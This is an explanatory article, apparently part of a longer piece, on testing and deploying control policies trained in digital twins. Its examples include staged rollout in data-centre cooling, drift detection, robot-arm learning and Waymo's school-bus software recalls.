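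Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley write that the approach already works in production in places such as hospitals, factories and power plants. They name no site and give no figures for rejected actions, failures or accidents. Van Schalkwyk, the lead author, works for XMPro, which sells software for industrial twins and agents.

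## Moving to the real system in stages, and what deployments have shown

The twin only approximates the real equipment, so a policy that has passed every simulated test may still make errors when it runs on that equipment. The operator of the server hall can connect the policy in four stages, so that these errors appear while they can do little damage.

| Stage | What is real | Evidence for moving on | Signs for stopping |
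|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Control computer, network and fan drives | Commands take effect in time, even after simulated faults | A delay or rounding error makes a simulated day fail |
| Shadow operation | Also the hall's readings, but only the baseline acts | Sensible proposals across varied weather and server load | Missing or unusual readings lead to erratic proposals |
| Limited authority | Also the effects of the candidate's actions, within set limits | Forecast errors stay as small as in earlier checks | Forecasts miss by more than a set margin, or the baseline has to take over |
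| Full operation | Everything | Good results through all seasons | A drift alarm, or conditions outside those tested |

### What each stage adds

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real control equipment to a simulated hall. The twin sends simulated readings over the hall's own network to the computer that will run the policy, and the computer sends its commands to a real fan drive on a test bench. Suppose the drive rounds every command down to a multiple of five. If a candidate policy sets the fan speed to 54%, which would keep the hottest inlet at 26.9 °C, the drive runs at 50% and the inlet reaches 28 °C. A purely simulated test would miss this unless someone had modeled the rounding. But the air is still simulated, so the twin with the fixed air leakage would show 24.6 °C and the candidate would pass.

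In shadow operation, the candidate receives the hall's live readings and calculates an action every five minutes, but only the baseline's actions reach the fans. A month gives 8,640 proposals based on real readings, including their gaps and errors. This stage is safe because the proposals have no effect, but that also limits what it can show. Suppose the candidate can lower the fan speed by at most two percentage points per step. While the baseline holds the fans at 80%, the candidate proposes 78% every time, which looks harmless. If it controlled the fans, it could continue to 76%, then 74%, and reach 50% after 75 minutes.

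Once the candidate has limited authority, its actions change the real temperatures for the first time. The operator can restrict it to certain hours, a narrow range of fan speeds or a few of the cooling units, with the baseline ready to take over. These restrictions also weaken the evidence. If the candidate runs four of eleven cooling units and those four cool too little, the controllers on the other seven may raise their fan speeds to compensate, so good results with four units are weak evidence that the candidate can run all eleven.

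Full operation exposes the candidate to heatwaves, clogged filters and replaced pumps. The baseline should stay installed in case it has to take over. The operator can also let the baseline run the hall on randomly chosen days to keep measuring how much electricity the candidate saves.

### When to stop

Counting failures is too slow for deciding when to move to the next stage. After thirty days without a failure, the zero-failure bound still allows a failure rate of up to 9.5% of days at 95% confidence. The operator needs a warning before any inlet overheats, and the error in the twin's forecasts can provide one.

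Suppose the operator lowers the candidate's minimum fan speed by five percentage points at a time and stops if the hottest inlet is more than 0.6 °C (twice the sensors' accuracy) warmer than forecast. The forecast from the twin with the fixed leakage is 0.5 °C too low at 75% and 0.8 °C too low at 70%, so the trial stops at 70%, with the inlet at a safe 24.1 °C. An operator who only watched for an inlet above 26 °C would get no warning until 55%.

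Each takeover by the baseline should count as a failure of the candidate, even if every inlet stayed below 27 °C. Otherwise the cut-out could give an unsafe candidate a perfect record.

The operator can also respond to a problem by reducing the policy's authority instead of removing it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has done this at least twice. Its defect report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because the software failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall. After an incident in bad weather, Waymo also tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps, according to Fox Business'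 *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

### Detecting drift

A twin that was accurate at release becomes less so as the hall changes. Engineers call this drift, and they can detect it by comparing each day's forecasts with the readings. A small lasting error is hard to see in a single day because ordinary variation hides it, so a common method adds up the errors over time:

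Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

Here eₜ is the average error on day t (measured temperature minus forecast), and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm sounds when the sum S passes a threshold h. This is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which factories have used since the 1950s to monitor production.

Suppose the daily errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, until clogged filters raise the mean to 0.1 °C. With k = 0.05 and h = 0.5, the sum then grows by about 0.05 a day, and the alarm sounds after about ten days. An alarm that sounds whenever a single day's error exceeds 0.3 °C would take 44 days on average. Without drift, either alarm would sound about once every two or three years.

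A twin that recalibrates itself every night can hide drift, because each recalibration makes its forecasts match the readings again. The operator should therefore keep a frozen copy of the simulator in which the candidate passed its tests, and run the alarm on that copy's forecasts. If the copy's forecast error grows, the hall is becoming less like the simulated one in which the candidate passed.

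Forecast errors reveal drift only at the settings in use. If a loose panel lets more air leak back at low fan speeds, forecasts at 80% fan speed remain accurate, and the error appears only when the candidate slows the fans. Accurate forecasts also don't show that conditions are still within the tested range. If new servers push the load above 90%, the worst-case claim no longer applies. The operator can watch for this by recording the share of steps outside the tested conditions.

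### What to test again after a change

The tests to repeat depend on what has changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Simulator or its parameters | All checks of the twin, then the candidate's simulated tests |
| Policy, including any retraining | Simulated tests on new days, shadow operation and limited authority |
| Pumps, fans or layout of the hall | New logs and checks of the twin, then the same tests as for a new policy |
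| Sensors, network or control software | Hardware-in-the-loop tests, shadow operation, and tests of every function that uses the changed data |

Replacing the simulator doesn't invalidate the policy's record in the hall, since neither the policy nor the hall has changed. A retrained policy has no record of its own, even if it was trained on its predecessor's data.

In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility*, Sun, Van and colleagues (2026) automated part of this cycle for a robot arm that has to reach a cube without hitting a box. A camera updates the positions of the objects in the twin. A virtual arm tries each task first, which takes one or two seconds, and the real arm moves only if the virtual one succeeds. If a change in the workspace makes the policy fail, the policy trains again in the twin, with demonstrations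 from a person, and has to pass the same test.

This works for changes the camera can detect. The method assumes that the camera stays still and every object rests on the table, so if somebody knocked the camera, the twin would put the box in the wrong place.

### Two cooling controllers in working data centres

In 2021, Meta began a pilot that uses a policy trained in a simulator to help cool one of its data centre regions. The simulator is a physics model of the building, including its geometry, materials and equipment. Starting from recorded conditions, Meta tried different actions in the simulator and trained the policy to choose those with the best results. It also trained the policy on simulated conditions that were not in the records.

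The policy controls only the airflow supplied to the servers, while temperature and humidity have separate control loops. Over about two years, the supply fans used 20% less energy on average and the site used 4% less water. Meta reports that temperatures never left the permitted range. These savings are much better evidence than DCVerse's, which came from the twin.

As a rule, fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so a 20% saving needs only about 7% less air. The reduction varied with conditions, but on average the policy seems to have stayed fairly close to the old controller's settings, where a simulator is most likely to be accurate. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about policies that would run the fans at half speed. Meta's account doesn't mention a shadow period or a fallback, and it omits the number of operating hours, which is needed to calculate a bound on the failure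 rate.

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a cooling policy without a simulator. They argue that simulators of server rooms take a lot of work to calibrate and are still too unrealistic for policies trained in them to have much success in real data centres. Meta's pilot is a counterexample, at least for a policy that controls a single setting. Zhan and colleagues' policy controlled up to 22 settings, the fan speed and water-valve opening of each of 11 cooling units.

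The policy learned from 15 to 20 months of logs from two rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The team trained a neural network to predict how the rooms' temperatures change. They used it to give the policy a compact description of the room, but did not generate simulated days for the policy to practise on. Because the logs covered only a narrow range of actions, training also penalised actions that differed from the recorded ones.

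The release followed stages similar to those above. The team first compared policies using the logs and inspected their proposed actions without carrying them out. The data centre's operator then let the policy control four cooling units in a room and later six, while the old controllers ran the rest. Finally, the policy controlled all ten or eleven units. During 2,000 hours of operation in 2024, it saved 14% to 21% of cooling energy and broke no safety limits.

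The savings may be overstated, because the energy measure covers the cooling units in the room but not the chillers that supply their cold water. The policy slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly further, so some of the work may have moved to the chillers. The largest savings, 20% and 21%, came from runs of 55 and 24 hours in autumn, which the team compared with days in May. In a fairer comparison, the team ran the policy on four units for two weeks and the old controllers for the next two weeks. The policy used less energy at every level of server load.

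The safety record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the hours were independent, 2,000 of them without a violation would rule out only rates above about one violation a month, at 95% confidence. But conditions in one hour strongly resemble those in the next, and the total combines periods when the policy controlled different numbers of units. Perhaps only a few of those hours provide much evidence about the finished system.

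Learning from logs does not by itself make a policy safe. Zhan and colleagues also tried several other methods on a 22-server testbed, and two of the learned controllers saved energy but let the air get too warm. The team could run that comparison only because the testbed held no customers' servers.

### Plasma, balloons and aircraft

Policies trained in simulators had already controlled other kinds of equipment. In 2020, a team from Google and the balloon company Loon reported in *Nature* that a learned policy could keep high-altitude balloons near a target by moving them up and down between winds. The team had trained it on historical weather data with random variations added. In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, it did better than Loon's previous controller.

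DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center followed in 2022 with a policy for controlling the magnetic coils of TCV, an experimental tokamak fusion reactor in Lausanne. The policy adjusted 19 coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma in several shapes. The team had trained it to avoid conditions that the simulator was known to model poorly. A conventional controller started each experiment, then handed control to the policy. Each experiment lasted only seconds, which limited how long the policy was in control.

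In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich described a racing drone called Swift that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They had corrected its simulator with data from real flights. The same year, learned controllers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the controllers off. According to DARPA, the US defence research agency behind the programme, its teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Because the software changed so much, a failure rate calculated from all the flights would not describe the last version.

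All four show that a policy can carry over from a simulator to difficult hardware. None of them ran long enough to measure a low failure rate. Winning races doesn't show that a drone rarely crashes, because one that crashes one time in ten can still become champion.

### Robots that finish learning on the real task

More recent work on robot arms uses the twin to shorten practice on the real machine. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TwinRL*, scanned a workspace with a smartphone and had a twin of it in about a quarter of an hour. Training then had three stages:

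1. The policy learned from 30 real demonstrations, along with simulated ones that covered more positions of the objects.
2. It practised in the twin, and its simulated runs became the starting stock of experience for learning on the robot.
3. It practised on the real arm, mostly from positions where it often failed in the twin. A person could take over when needed.

Across four tasks, such as inserting a block into a slot, this took about 20 minutes of real practice per task, at least 30% less than earlier methods. The finished policies succeeded in 95% of trials on average. For one kind of block, simulated demonstrations raised the success rate before real practice from 27% to as much as 70%, and the remaining improvement had to come from practice on the real arm.

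When the team ran the same policy in the twin and on the real robot, the success rates sometimes differed, but the hard positions were largely the same. This agreement is rough, because each position had only five trials. But a twin that ranks positions correctly can still be used to choose which positions to practice, even if its success rates are wrong.

Most of the remaining failures involved contact. The arm knocked a banana aside while reaching for it, or friction pushed a block out of line. The twin moves objects along set paths and does not calculate the forces between them, so it could not have predicted these failures well. Simulated failures were also not much use for learning. The policy reached 100% success after 3,500 steps on the real arm when its stored experience included 20 successful runs from the twin, but only 70% after 7,000 steps when 40 failed runs were added. Xu and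 colleagues suspect that the twin's failures were too unlike the real arm's.

In *TwinBridge*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also used the twin to supply feedback during real practice. A simulator contains the exact position of every object, so it can label each simulated image with how far the task has progressed. The team trained a neural network on these labelled images and a few real recordings, then used it to estimate progress from the real robot's cameras. The robot received credit for each part of a task only once, so it couldn't collect extra reward by pulling a tube out and pushing it back in.

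They tested the method on five laboratory tasks, including loading a centrifuge and using a pipette, with at most 25 minutes of real practice each. The table counts successes in the last ten attempts at each task:

| What the twin supplied | Successes in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Starting policy and feedback | 49 |
| Feedback only | 46 |
| Neither (a similar method, with feedback only on the final outcome) | 22 |

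The feedback made a larger difference than the starting policy. The three extra successes with the starting policy could easily be due to chance, but the robot did reach 80% success at picking up a tube sooner with it, after 3.9 minutes instead of 9.2.

Both methods still need practice on the real system, and that practice changes the policy. Passing tests in the twin beforehand therefore doesn't certify the final policy. This kind of learning also needs a task in which mistakes do little harm and a person can step in. The operator of the server hall, for example, could not let a policy overheat the servers for 20 minutes to improve it.

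### A software change that failed on the road

Waymo's trouble with school buses is an unusually well-documented failure of a system that had already driven many miles. The company has long used simulation to test its software, but the recall filing doesn't describe any simulated tests of the faulty release, so it is impossible to say which simulation the release passed, if any. The filing does describe the fault in enough detail to work out what a test would have needed to find it.

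According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

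Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that cars were passing school buses more often. The company installed a fix across the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations for passing school buses. No collisions had occurred. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December.

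The cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA, so twelve citations in seven weeks is about one per 1.2 million miles, although police presumably missed some cases. At that rate, a simulation of a million miles of perfectly realistic traffic would have had a 43% chance of containing no case that led to a citation. Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025, but with earlier software, so that record gave no assurance about the newer version.

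A targeted test could have found the fault much sooner, but only if it included the new prediction method and the older feature together, since neither caused the problem alone. The test would also have had to continue after the car stopped, because the car would have passed a test that scored only whether it stopped for the bus.

Waymo installed the fix gradually, which left little time to see whether it worked. If updated cars drove half of the miles during those 12 days, they would still have had about a one in four chance of receiving no citations even if the fix did nothing. Waymo could also use its own monitoring, which detects cases that no police officer sees.

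More incidents followed, including one on 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, where a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus had its signals on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, states that the assistant wrongly answered "No". The car then passed the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

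A simulation of the car alone could not have revealed this failure, because a human assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer. The assistant's job was to help when the software had low confidence, so the assistant is part of the system that needs testing. A better test would include wrong and late answers at a realistic rate, and measure whether the car checks an answer that contradicts its cameras before acting on it.

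Waymo also ran a staged test with real vehicles, spending four hours testing two cars with seven school buses from different manufacturers, according to an article included in testimony to the Oregon Legislature. The person who had provided the buses said two or three more violations followed. A staged test has real buses and sensors, but it may lack the surrounding traffic that caused the software's error.

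On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, which suggests improvement, but schools were closed for part of that period.

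### How much credit the twin deserves

A successful deployment tests the policy together with its safeguards. The tokamak policy took over from a conventional controller, the X-62A had safety pilots, and people could correct the robot arms during practice. If the server hall's candidate runs for a year with a cut-out at 26 °C and no inlet reaches 27 °C, that is evidence about the candidate and the cut-out together. The number of times the cut-out acted would show how much of that result was due to the candidate alone.

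The twin's contribution to the policy is even harder to determine. Meta did not compare its policy with one trained only on logs, and Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that such a policy might also have saved energy. The two savings can't be compared directly, because Meta's are for supply fans in buildings cooled by outside air, while Zhan and colleagues' are for cooling units that use chilled water. TwinBridge offers better evidence, because the same robot learned the same tasks with and without the twin's starting policy, but its result concerns the speed of learning, not safety after release.

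Published successes are also a selected sample, so they can exaggerate the benefit, just as the best score among many candidates can. Suppose ten companies try cooling policies that save nothing, and the measured savings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If only the company with the best result publishes it, the published saving will average about 15%.

US rules require carmakers to report safety defects. This is one reason the public record describes failures of driverless cars in detail but includes hardly any failures of cooling policies. The lack of public reports doesn't mean that cooling policies rarely fail. The record on driverless cars also has gaps. In the public copy of Waymo's answers to a separate NHTSA inquiry about school zones, the space for explaining how the software's approach varies by location is blank.

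Companies could make their pilots more informative by publishing the twin's predicted savings and failure rate before the pilot starts, and the measured results afterward, whatever they are.
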